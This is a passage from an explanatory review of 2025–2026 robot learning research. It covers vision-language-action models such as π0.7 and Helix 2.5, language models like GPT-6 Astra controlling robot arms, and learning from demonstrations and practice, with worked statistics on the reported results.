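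Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes generalisation, rather than dexterity, as the biggest challenge in robotics. The company trained its model $\pi_{0.5}$ on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes, along with data from other robots, spoken instructions and labelled pictures from the web. The model could do household tasks in homes not in its training data.

### How a vision-language-action model works

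*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) describes a successor with about 5 billion parameters. Most belong to Gemma 3, a vision-language model already trained on pictures and text, which processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses Gemma's internal features to produce the movements.

The model takes images from up to four cameras, along with up to six past frames from each, one second apart. The past frames let the robot keep track of, for example, where it has already looked for an object. The vision network compresses these frames so that a history takes up no more of the model's input than a single image.

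Training makes the recorded movements as probable as possible, given what the robot sensed and the prompt that came with the recording:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\big].$$

Here $o_{t-T:t}$ stands for the recent images and joint angles, $C_t$ for the prompt and $a_{t:t+H}$ for a chunk of 50 movements. On a robot that moves 50 times a second, a chunk covers one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements and then switches to a newer chunk.

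The action expert must not simply average the demonstrators' different ways of doing a job, because the average of a path to the left of a chair and one to the right leads into the chair. The action expert avoids this with a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a recorded chunk $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$a^\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau a, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

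and the network learns to predict $a - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recording. In use, it starts from fresh noise and takes five steps in the directions it predicts. Some starting points lead to a path on the left of the chair and others to one on the right.

Training on movement could damage what Gemma has already learned about pictures and words. Ai and colleagues therefore stop the action expert's training signal from changing Gemma. Instead, they train Gemma to predict the same movements as discrete symbols, much as it predicts words, because this training is more stable.

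### Labels for good and bad recordings

The training data for $\pi_{0.7}$ include clumsy demonstrations, failures, and runs by earlier models, some of them trained on a single task with reinforcement learning. They also include first-person videos filmed by people. This adds variety, but a policy that imitated everything equally would also imitate the mistakes.

Ai and colleagues deal with this by describing each recording in its prompt. A prompt for peeling vegetables gives the task, the current step ("pick up the peeler"), the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that part. The model can then learn what a bad attempt looks like without treating it as an example to follow. In use, engineers always ask for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reached.

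The researchers tested the labels on laundry folding by training separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them. Models trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell, while models trained without labels could get worse.

The researchers can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. At each of the five steps, the action expert computes one direction with the labels, $g_{\text{with}}$, and one without them, $g_{\text{without}}$, and follows

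$$g = g_{\text{with}} + \beta\,(g_{\text{with}} - g_{\text{without}}),$$

with $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2. If the labels change one movement from 1.0 to 1.2, for example, $\beta = 1.7$ increases it to 1.54.

### Pictures of the next step

An instruction such as "open the fridge door" leaves out how to grip the handle, so the prompt can also contain subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see once the robot has finished the step. A separate world model generates these images from the current view and the instruction by predicting how the scene will look later. It makes new ones every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes.

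The world model started as a 14-billion-parameter image generator trained on the web, so it can often generate an image of the result of an action that no robot in the data ever performed. This makes the policy's task easier, since it only has to find movements that lead from the current image to the next one. Training became so easy that Ai and colleagues included subgoal images in only a quarter of the examples. They also randomly left out other parts of the prompt so that the model would work even when some are missing.

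Generated images differ slightly from real ones, so a policy trained only on real future images would face covariate shift as soon as it was deployed. Ai and colleagues therefore mixed many generated images into the training data.

### New rooms and a new robot

Ai and colleagues tested instruction following in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. They used 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items, using furniture and wiping up spills. $\pi_{0.7}$ followed a high share of the instructions and clearly beat $\pi_{0.5}$ and the intermediate model $\pi_{0.6}$. The score counts each instruction separately, so a robot that follows 90% of them would complete a sequence of six only 53% of the time if its errors are independent. Six rooms is also a small sample.

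Other tests reversed tasks from the training data. In that data, robots always put dishes in a tub and rubbish in the bin, and the new instruction was to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin. $\pi_{0.7}$ did much better than its predecessors, which tended to repeat the familiar behaviour. It needed the subgoal images to succeed at moving food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of the task in its training data.

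In the most striking result, $\pi_{0.7}$ folded shirts with a pair of large industrial UR5e arms. The training data showed these arms doing other jobs, but all the folding came from smaller, lighter robots. Operators of the small robots often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. Rather than merely copy this motion, $\pi_{0.7}$ gripped the cloth from straight above, which better suits the position and shape of the large arms.

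For comparison, ten expert operators tried the same task by remote control. They averaged 375 hours of experience with various robots, but none had folded a shirt with these arms.

| | Shirts folded successfully | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.7}$ | 80% | 85.6% |
| Expert operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The operators were on their first attempts and would probably have improved with practice, while the model's parameters stayed fixed. Even so, the result means a company could collect data on cheap, light robots and use some of it for heavy ones that are hard to steer by hand.

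### Coaching a robot through a new task

$\pi_{0.7}$ could do some short tasks that nobody had deliberately recorded, such as pressing the plunger of a coffee press or wiping a pair of headphones. It could not do longer tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer when given only that instruction. That job has several stages and can take up to five minutes.

$\pi_{0.7}$ could load the air fryer when a person coached it. The person told the robot to grasp the fryer's handle, open it, pick up the sweet potato, put it inside and close the fryer, waiting for each step to be finished before giving the next. The model could therefore already produce the movements but lacked a plan for the whole task. Earlier models did very badly with the same coaching because they did not follow the instructions well enough.

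Ai and colleagues then trained a second model on the coach's instructions, without anyone having to steer the robot's arms. This model looks at the scene and chooses the next instruction. With it in place of the coach, the robot did about as well on five new tasks as it had with a person. But the method can only arrange skills that the policy already has, so a coach could not talk the robot through a grip it is unable to make.

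### How new is a new task?

To test whether variety itself matters, Ai and colleagues trained one model without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first model did much worse on new short tasks even though both had the same amount of data, so the benefit of the varied data does not come from quantity alone. But the varied data may also contain the recordings that most resemble the test tasks. The experiment therefore supports training on varied data, but it does not show whether the model recombines skills from very different tasks or relies on recordings similar to the test tasks.

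Ai and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They did not deliberately collect data for the new tasks, but their dataset is so large that it may contain related skills under other labels or as parts of other tasks. For example, the robot data contained no recordings of anyone loading an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. They argue that this hardly matters in practice, because a user who can simply ask for a task does not care whether the robot is inventing a new skill or recombining skills it has already learned.

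This is true of a task that works, but someone deciding whether to trust the robot with an untested task needs to know how closely the most similar training recordings match it, and the dataset is so large that even its makers have trouble finding out. $\pi_{0.7}$ often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot.

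### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

$\pi_{0.7}$ started from a model trained on web data, but Figure's Helix 2.5 started from random weights and was pretrained only on Index, the company's collection of recorded human behaviour. Figure had already reported in *Project Go-Big* that a humanoid could learn to navigate from human video alone. In September 2026, Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test the new model.

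*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of Figure's report, sets out the tasks and time limits:

- **Toys:** put all of 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, within one minute per toy.
- **Towels:** fold four towels and put them in a basket, within three minutes per towel.
- **Bed:** place two pillows and both top corners of the duvet at the head of the bed and spread the duvet, with one minute for each pillow and each side.

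A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, and as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. Figure checked the toys, towels and bedding against its task data, first with an AI model and then by hand. It had already trained the robot for the three tasks by adapting the pretrained model to each one with recordings from other places. This produced three separate policies, which Figure did not change between homes.

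A second set of policies had the same design and the same task recordings but no pretraining.

| Task | Without pretraining | With pretraining on Index |
|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the overall rate without pretraining as 9%, but Park notes that the counts work out at 8.3%. ifanr (爱范儿), in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), reports that the evaluation was blind and that no test task made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. That small share could still be many hours of recordings, because the collection is very large. Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, and 1.90% of one day's growth would be about 960 hours.

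The comparison shows that pretraining on human behaviour is far better than none. Most other robot models, including Figure's Helix 02, start from a network trained on pictures and text. The experiment does not show how much better Index is than a model that starts that way.

### How precise is 56%?

If all 420 trials were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.564 \times 0.436}{420}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points},$$

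which gives a range of about 52% to 61%. But trials in the same home share a bed, a floor and a lamp. With an average of $m = 14$ trials per home, and with $\rho$ for how strongly results within a home are correlated, the margin grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

At $\rho = 0.2$, the margin is 9 points and the range is 47% to 65%. At $\rho = 1$, each home would count as a single trial, and the range would be 39% to 74%. We can't calculate $\rho$ from the totals, but it must be less than 1, because at $\rho = 1$ about 13 of the 30 homes would have had no successes, and Figure says the robot succeeded at least once in every home. By the 3/n rule, the robot would therefore probably fail every trial in fewer than 10% of similar homes.

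The advantage over the policies without pretraining is statistically clear. Even if each home counted as one trial, the 48-point gap would be more than four times its standard error.

None of these ranges covers other kinds of homes. The reporter for GeekPark (极客公园), in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), found the result impressive but thought the rented homes still looked like 30 well-lit showrooms. A family home with a dog, a dim hallway and laundry on the stairs might be much harder.

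### Is 56% generalisation?

Two people who work on competing or related robots criticised the result within days. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out the robot had failed in nearly half its trials. Zhao thinks useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. A robot that works around children and breakable things has to succeed nearly every time before anyone can leave it unsupervised.

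GeekPark reports that Sunday's model, ACT-2, completed 778 of 785 clothes-folding attempts, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved one garment, while each Helix trial required four towels in a row. If each item succeeds or fails independently, Helix 2.5 would have handled about 89% of towels correctly, since $0.89^4 \approx 0.62$. This per-item gap is smaller than the gap between the headline figures but still large, and a fair comparison would also need similar homes and fabrics.

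The same calculation makes the toy result look better. Clearing all 14 toys 40% of the time corresponds to a success rate of about 94% per toy. To clear the room 90% of the time, the robot would need about 99.25% per toy, or roughly an eighth as many errors.

Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and now develops humanoids, praised Figure for publishing its failures but said the numbers prove that imitation learning does not generalise. On this view, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

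That definition combines two shortcomings. A robot may fail in a new home because the home is new or because the robot is clumsy everywhere. Running the same policy in a familiar home shows which is the cause. If the policy succeeds 95% of the time there, the new homes are the problem. If it succeeds 56% of the time there too, it generalises well but lacks skill.

Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy that had learned the same task from data collected at its own test site. Helix 2.5 used half as much task data and succeeded about as often in the 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 did at that site. This suggests that many of the remaining failures come from the difficulty of the tasks. But the two models differ in many ways, so testing Helix 2.5 in a home it had trained in would be stronger evidence.

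GeekPark reports that some roboticists now expect more from generalisation because of GPT-6, a general-purpose model that can try an unfamiliar task, observe the result and correct itself.

### What more data might do

Supporters of scaling answer that 56% is an early point on a rising curve. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* similarly compares robots to an early language model, but notes that they still struggle with simple jobs such as untangling cables. The start-up Generalist made the scaling argument before Figure did. In 2025, it reported a relationship for GEN-0 between a robot's performance and the amount of pretraining data, model size and training computation. It continued in the same direction with GEN-1 and GEN-1.5.

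Figure's evidence comes from four models trained on nested subsets of Index, with one, two, four and eight times as much data. Model size and later training on robot tasks were the same for all four. Tencent Tech (腾讯科技), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, reports that the error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly with each doubling of the data. Figure used the three models trained on less data to predict the error of the fourth, and was off by only 0.54% of the total improvement.

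Scaling laws often take the form

$$L(D) = L_\infty + A\,D^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $D$ is the amount of data and $L_\infty$ is an error that no amount of data removes. On such a curve, each doubling brings a fixed fraction of the previous improvement. If the error fell from 1.00 to 0.90 and then to 0.82, the next drop would be 0.064, to about 0.756. Three points are enough to fix the three unknowns in this formula, so only the fourth tests whether the curve is right. Figure's prediction passed that test very well, but it was one test, over a range of three doublings.

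The larger problem is that the curve shows prediction error, while homeowners care whether the robot makes the bed. A model can predict recorded actions more accurately and still behave worse, as happened with the imitation-trained driving models that learned to rely on the car's past positions. Figure measured real success only with full pretraining and with none, so its results don't show how success grows between those two points or beyond them.

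The amount of data a robot needs depends heavily on how quickly its errors fall as the data grows. To cut its errors per toy to an eighth, it would need about eight times as much data if each doubling halved them, but about 640 times as much if each doubling removed only a fifth. The published curve is compatible with either rate. Figure has nevertheless initially committed $3.5 billion to computing power, which it plans to start installing in the second half of 2027.

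More data of the same kind would also leave gaps. Recordings of people contain few of the mistakes a robot makes with its hands and balance, and Index will not include events that never occur in anyone's home, however large it grows.

### Robots that the model has never controlled

Index is meant to transfer skills from people to one type of humanoid. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes an attempt to use no data from the target robot. Its model, Dream-1, released in October 2026, is a world action model, which learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act. A customer connects a robot over the internet, and the model can start working without any demonstrations from that robot.

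The company's earlier research had come close to this. In February 2026, its team released a model called DreamZero, which could do tasks absent from its training after training on just 30 minutes of data from a new robot. Dream-1 doesn't need that data. Dream Labs says it works even when the robot, task and place are all unseen. In one demonstration, it controlled the PR2, a research robot from 18 years ago.

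Dream Labs calls these results "early signs" of generalisation to new robots. Dream-1 works with many two-armed robots that have parallel-finger grippers, so a new robot still has to resemble the familiar ones in its basic design. The published evidence is mainly selected recordings, including up to five chosen runs for each of 27 simulated robots.

Selected recordings show that a robot can succeed, but not how often it does. A robot that succeeds in one of every ten attempts, on average, has a 96% chance of producing at least one good recording in 30. The shirt-folding test of $\pi_{0.7}$ gives a success rate, but the training data already included the robot arms used, doing other jobs. Measuring how well a model controls a robot absent from its training data would require choosing the robots and tasks in advance and counting every attempt.

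## Adapting to a new task during deployment

However broad its training, a robot will eventually get a job it has never done. The owner of the eleventh kitchen, for example, might buy a jar with an unusual clip and want the robot to open it. One way to teach the robot is to keep the policy's parameters fixed and change its input, such as by adding a recording of someone opening the jar. A coach who talks $\pi_{0.7}$ through a new task changes the input with words. The other way is to update the parameters by training on the robot's own attempts. This takes hours or days instead of seconds, but it can make the robot faster and more reliable than the people who taught it.

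### Learning from one demonstration

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a model that can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstration is a recording of sensor readings and movements. A person usually makes it with a pair of handheld grippers, but it can also come from the robot itself.

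GEN-1.5 can take in 30 seconds of video and other sensor data at a time. An engineer drags the demonstration into this window, and the rest holds what the robot is currently sensing. The model then produces movements that continue the sequence, much as a language model given one question with its answer answers the next one. Copying the recorded movements would not work if the jar stood somewhere else or had a wider lid, so the model has to infer the goal. The window also limits how much an engineer can show the model, since a 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for the robot's own attempt, and two leave 6.

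After one demonstration, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, including opening jars, handling zips and taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations) and ten small updates to its parameters, it succeeded 83% of the time. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of such updates. Generalist AI calls the skills learned from a single demonstration more brittle than those learned by fine-tuning, although the robot can recover from some mistakes.

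An engineer can also put two demonstrations in the context window, such as unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, and the robot does one after the other. If each part succeeded 59% of the time, independently of the other, the whole job would succeed only about 35% of the time.

As with $\pi_{0.7}$, it is hard to say how new these tasks are to the model. Generalist AI did not deliberately add them to the pretraining data, but the model trained for more than eight months on recordings from homes, warehouses and factories, which probably contain many jars and zips. The company describes the process as "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Ten updates changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, which fits that description.

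Some evidence suggests that the model can go beyond its training data. A demonstration recorded in a simulator worked on the real robot, although the pretraining data contained no simulations. After fine-tuning on videos of a brush sweeping a block into a bowl, the robot used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it in. A search of 1.9 million pretraining scenes found nothing closely resembling this. However, these are selected examples without success rates. Models trained only to put one block into one bowl also sometimes sorted several blocks by colour without being asked, which might be welcome when tidying toys but not when handling someone's medicines.

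### General language models as robot controllers

A language model can also adapt to a task by reasoning about it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on 3 September 2026, and people soon found that it could control robot arms. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions, such as "pick up the rag", to another model that produced the movements. Astra instead specifies the positions that the gripper should move to.

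*VICTR* (2026), a paper on learning from demonstrations, describes a typical loop. The model, Astra, receives the instruction, images from the robot's head and wrist cameras, and the measured state of the arms. It reasons about the scene and sends a sequence of gripper movements lasting one to three seconds. Ordinary software calculates the joint angles for each gripper position (inverse kinematics) and moves the motors. Astra then gets new images and plans the next few seconds. If the gripper has closed beside a jar instead of around it, Astra can detect this and try again.

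机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports two tests from September. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in 2 of 20. The 95% confidence intervals are wide because there were so few attempts, but they are still far apart, at about 75% to 100% for the block and 1% to 32% for the puzzle piece.

A test by the data company Toloka shows why this kind of control suits unfamiliar objects. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compares two ways of using Astra to control a robot arm: having it steer the arm directly from camera images, and having it write a conventional program that detects objects, builds a 3D model of the scene and plans the arm's path. In the harder test, the robot had to pick a named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. The program succeeded in 30% of 20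 scenes and direct control in 90%. The program usually identified the right object, but it failed almost every time on odd shapes such as clamps, because somebody would have had to anticipate each shape. When Astra could only choose from ready-made movements using a text description, it succeeded 25% of the time even in the easier test, which had one object and one container.

Results like these become outdated quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on 16 tasks that XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, runs on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%. Two months later, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot policies, ahead of every model built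 specifically for robots. On precision tasks, Playground found no measurable progress between August 2025 and August 2026, then large gains in the next three months.

### Practising and keeping notes

A language model can practise without any change to its parameters if it writes down what it learns. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes AA-Robotics-Sim, a benchmark that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built around this idea. Each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model gets five practice episodes per task, each in a new scene, and may write notes and code. Only these files are kept after practice. The model then attempts the task in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each attempt with a fresh copy of the files.

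This arrangement favours lessons that generalise, such as "the hand closes two centimetres lower than commanded", over lessons specific to one room, such as "turn left after the sofa". Each attempt starts from the same files, so a model also can't use the first test scene to prepare for the second.

The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, pouring water through a coffee filter and carrying a box to a shelf. An episode earns 100 points for full success and fewer for partial progress. The table shows the three best models.

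| Model | Score | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Astra's 61 successes contribute 61 points to its average score of 71, so its other 39 episodes averaged about 26 points each. It succeeded every time at the piano and abacus tasks and at fitting a part onto a cart. In the navigation task, every model reached the goal every time without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Among these tasks, knowing the right answer was apparently much easier than handling cloth or placing a dish in a narrow slot.

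All the scores were measured after practice, so they combine what a model learned in five episodes with what it could already do. Other evidence on what helps these models is mixed. When OpenAI's Thijs Simonian had Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, Williams found the result after five attempts astonishingly good. 机器之心 describes another demonstration in which Astra received a video of a person doing a new task and copied the task on the first try.

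In a more controlled comparison, *VICTR* gave Astra ten demonstrations of a task and required it to name the parts it was using for each movement. When putting a square on a peg, Astra succeeded 20% of the time with or without the demonstrations, although they raised its average progress from 40% to 50%. In a sorting task, it never succeeded, and the demonstrations made no difference to its progress. Demonstrations helped $\pi_{0.5}$ more when the paper's own method supplied them. One likely reason they helped Astra so little is that it already understands what it should do, and a recording doesn't help it do so more precisely. *VICTR* suggests that Astra might learn more from its own attempts, with feedback on which ones succeeded. AA-Robotics-Sim provides something close to this.

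### Why a slow model can plan but not balance

If a robot runs at $f$ control steps per second and a model takes $d$ seconds to reply, the number of steps that pass before the answer arrives is

$$N = f\,d.$$

At 50 steps a second, a two-second reply costs 100 steps. That hardly matters for a jar on a counter, which will still be there two seconds later. A standing robot has no such luxury. Treat it as a mass at the top of a one-metre rod that leans by a small angle $\theta_0$ from the vertical. If nothing corrects the lean, it grows as

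$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right),$$

where $g$ is 9.8 m/s² and $l$ is the length of the rod. During one control step of 0.02 seconds, the lean grows by 0.2%, which is easy to correct. In two seconds it grows 262-fold, so a lean of 0.1° becomes 26° and the robot is falling by the time the reply arrives. 机器之心 reports that an attempt to have Astra control a four-legged robot directly at 50 steps a second lasted only five seconds, because the model was too slow.

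Researchers can pause a simulation while the model generates a reply. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) did this for a walking humanoid. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 replies that averaged 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. Controlling a real robot this way would require the model to run more than 300 times faster.

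Models built for robots avoid much of this delay through action chunking. $\pi^*_{0.6}$, for example, takes 0.10 to 0.15 seconds to plan one second of movement, so the next chunk is ready before the current one runs out.

The obvious remedy is to divide the work so that a language model can decide where to go and what to grasp while a small, fast policy keeps the robot upright, as walking controllers trained in simulation already do. When the Galbot Team gave Astra pretrained controllers for the humanoid's body, Astra beat the baseline methods on 13 of 30 tasks. For robot arms, the team combined Astra with $\pi_{0.5}$. Astra corrected the choice of target and brought the gripper into a good position, and $\pi_{0.5}$ handled the close-range manipulation. This combination succeeded 48% of the time on selected tasks from RoboDojo, a manipulation benchmark.

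Close work is hard for a slow model because forces change much faster than it can respond. Suppose an arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, and the model places its target 2 mm below the surface of a table. The arm presses down with $5000 \times 0.002 = 10$ newtons, roughly the weight of a full one-litre bottle. An error of 1 cm would produce 50 newtons, enough to break a thin glass. The two cases look almost the same on camera until something bends or slips. This probably explains part of the difference between the block and the puzzle piece. The arm can drop a block into a bowl from almost anywhere above it, but it has to slide the puzzle piece in without jamming it. The Galbot Team also found that when Astra controlled a hand directly, it struggled to coordinate the contacts of several fingers.

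Cost is another obstacle. Toropov paid about $5 per episode. At that price, ten jobs a day would cost a household about $18,000 a year. Playground forecasts that within a year the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark, in minutes and for about $12 each, if progress continues at its pace since September. That might be good value for repairing a machine but not for clearing a table.

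Researchers disagree about how successful this approach will be. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that a single large model could eventually be very good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over robotics, because it is slow to react to sudden changes and far too large to run on the robot. Even if speed and cost improve, a robot that relies on a remote computer needs a policy it can run onboard when the connection fails.

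### Deciding what to do with unfamiliar obstacles

In some new situations, a robot has to decide what it should do before it tries anything. If a trolley blocks the corridor to the kitchen, the robot can push it aside when it is empty but should leave it alone when it carries wine glasses. *MessyNav* (Llontop, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to make this decision without any training for the task. For each object in the camera image, the model answers whether the robot can move it and whether it should, considering if the object is fragile, valuable, unstable or carefully arranged. A separate step then plans which objects to push, pick up or drive around.

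Llontop and colleagues tested the first step on 217 objects in 100 photographs. MessyNav classified 85.7% of them correctly. A rule that let the robot move only objects under 20 cm tall scored 59.9%, barely above the 56.7% for never touching anything. A system with one fixed answer for each kind of object scored 66.4%, even though its list covered every kind in the test. Such a system must give the same answer for an empty trolley and a trolley full of glasses. Replacing MessyNav's vision-language model with either of two others changed its accuracy by less than two points.

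On a real robot, MessyNav reached the goal without unsafe contact in 10 of 15 scenes. When the researchers removed the separate classification step and let the model plan directly from the image, it succeeded in 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a larger test of the plans alone, with 15 runs on each of 55 scenes, the separate step raised success from 55.4% to 62.4%. Llontop and colleagues found this gain statistically significant across runs, but every run used the same 55 scenes, so it is less certain how well the gain would carry over to new ones. At night, the separate step lowered success from 44.2% to 29.2%, probably because small clues such as a "fragile" sticker were hard to see.

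Reasoning before acting is valuable because some mistakes, such as smashing a vase, cannot be undone. But MessyNav does not store the results of its actions, so the robot may try again to lift a backpack that was too heavy.

### Training on the robot's own attempts

The second route changes the policy itself. Physical Intelligence (2025) compares it to learning to assemble boxes, where a good teacher first demonstrates, then corrects your mistakes, then leaves you to practise. Most earlier robot models learned only from demonstrations. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, November 2025) added corrections and practice to the training of a vision-language-action model.

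Success or failure at the end of a ten-minute job gives little information about which of the thousands of movements helped. Amin and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict how many steps remain until the job is done. The robot loses one point per step and a large number of points if the attempt fails, so the prediction $V$ is negative and rises towards zero as the job progresses. With $r$ for the points at each step and $o$ for what the robot observes, the advantage of the movements over the next $N$ steps is

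$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the network predicts that 100 steps remain, so $V = -100$. The robot takes 50 steps, and the network then predicts 40 more. The advantage is $-50 - 40 + 100 = 10$, so the robot has saved ten steps. If the robot instead crumples the shirt during those 50 steps and the network predicts 80 more, the advantage is $-50 - 80 + 100 = -30$.

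The software labels each piece of recorded movement "positive" if its advantage passes a threshold and "negative" otherwise. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the software always labels the correction "positive". The model's prompt includes these labels during training. When the robot is in use, the prompt always contains the "positive" label, and the later $\pi_{0.7}$ uses its quality labels in a similar way.

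Training on its own attempts helped the robot most on the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. It completed more than twice as many of these jobs per hour, and its failure rate roughly halved. Its success rate exceeded 90% on every task except folding varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

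The robot improves only between rounds of work, when engineers retrain the model on a batch of attempts and send it back. For T-shirts, four robots collected 300 attempts per round without any corrections, and the number folded per hour rose by 50% over two rounds. Assembling cardboard boxes took 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections per round. At the full ten minutes per attempt, that would be 160 hours of robot time. Retraining took an average of 200 hours of processing on a high-end graphics chip.

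This method is well suited to correcting a known weakness. In one test, Amin and colleagues laid a T-shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. But they tested each policy in the setting where it had practised, so the results show that a robot can adapt to a particular place, but not whether the improved skill transfers to others.

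### Adjusting only the difficult part

Retraining a model with billions of parameters is slow, and the model may already do much of a job well. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) leave the large model fixed during practice and train a small network that adjusts the model's movements. They applied this method to the few seconds that decide whether a job succeeds, such as when a plug enters a socket.

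The small network needs a compact description of the scene. Xu and colleagues get one by compressing the large model's internal features into a single list of numbers, the RL token. They train the compression so that another network can reconstruct the original features from the token, which forces the token to keep as much information as possible. The small network receives the token, the robot's joint or gripper positions, and the large model's proposed movements $\tilde a$. It outputs revised movements $a$ that minimise

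$$-Q(x, a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the situation, $Q$ is a learned estimate of how likely the movements are to lead to success soon, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the proposal.

For example, if moving the plug $\delta$ millimetres to the left of the proposal raises $Q$ by $4\delta$, the best shift minimises $-4\delta + \beta\delta^2$, which gives $\delta = 2/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ the robot moves the plug 2 mm, and with $\beta = 4$ only 0.5 mm. A high penalty keeps the robot close to behaviour that mostly works, while a low one lets it find better movements but also worse ones. Removing the penalty altogether reduced performance more than any other change the researchers tried.

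The researchers tested the method on driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and a network cable. For each task, they first fine-tuned the large model on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations. The robot then practised 400 to 1,000 times, which produced 15 minutes to 5 hours of data. In the hardest part of the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. The robot could already plug in the charger and network cable fairly reliably, but it became about three times as fast. Half of its network cable insertions were faster than the fastest human demonstration. It had learned to press and wiggle the plug, which no demonstrator had done.

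The hours of data understate the time needed because they leave out resetting the scene and other delays. The first five minutes of data for the network cable took about 40 minutes to collect.

### Forgetting old skills

Training on one task can damage others because they share the same parameters. Suppose a model already does an old task about as well as its parameters allow, so that its error $L_{\text{old}}$ is at a minimum. If training on a new task changes the parameters $\theta$ by $\Delta$, the error on the old task becomes approximately

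$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta,$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the error rises in each direction. Doubling the change quadruples the damage, while a change one tenth as large does only a hundredth of it. Direction matters too, since a large change does no harm where the old task is insensitive to it.

Generalist AI found that its robots improvised more often after fewer updates, presumably because they stayed closer to what they had learned in pretraining. A robot that has spent a week practising only how to open one jar may open it perfectly but be worse at finding another way when the lid sticks. This is a reason to prefer small updates, such as those in GEN-1.5.

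Amin and colleagues limit the damage by starting every round from the original pretrained model and training it on all the data collected for the task so far. They do this because continuing from the previous round could let the model drift. They also train a separate specialist for each task, so a household with 50 chores would need 50 versions of the model and a way to choose between them. With the RL token, practice can't damage the large model, but the fine-tuning beforehand still can. Notes and demonstrations avoid the problem, since deleting them returns the model to its earlier state.

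### Practising safely and judging the result

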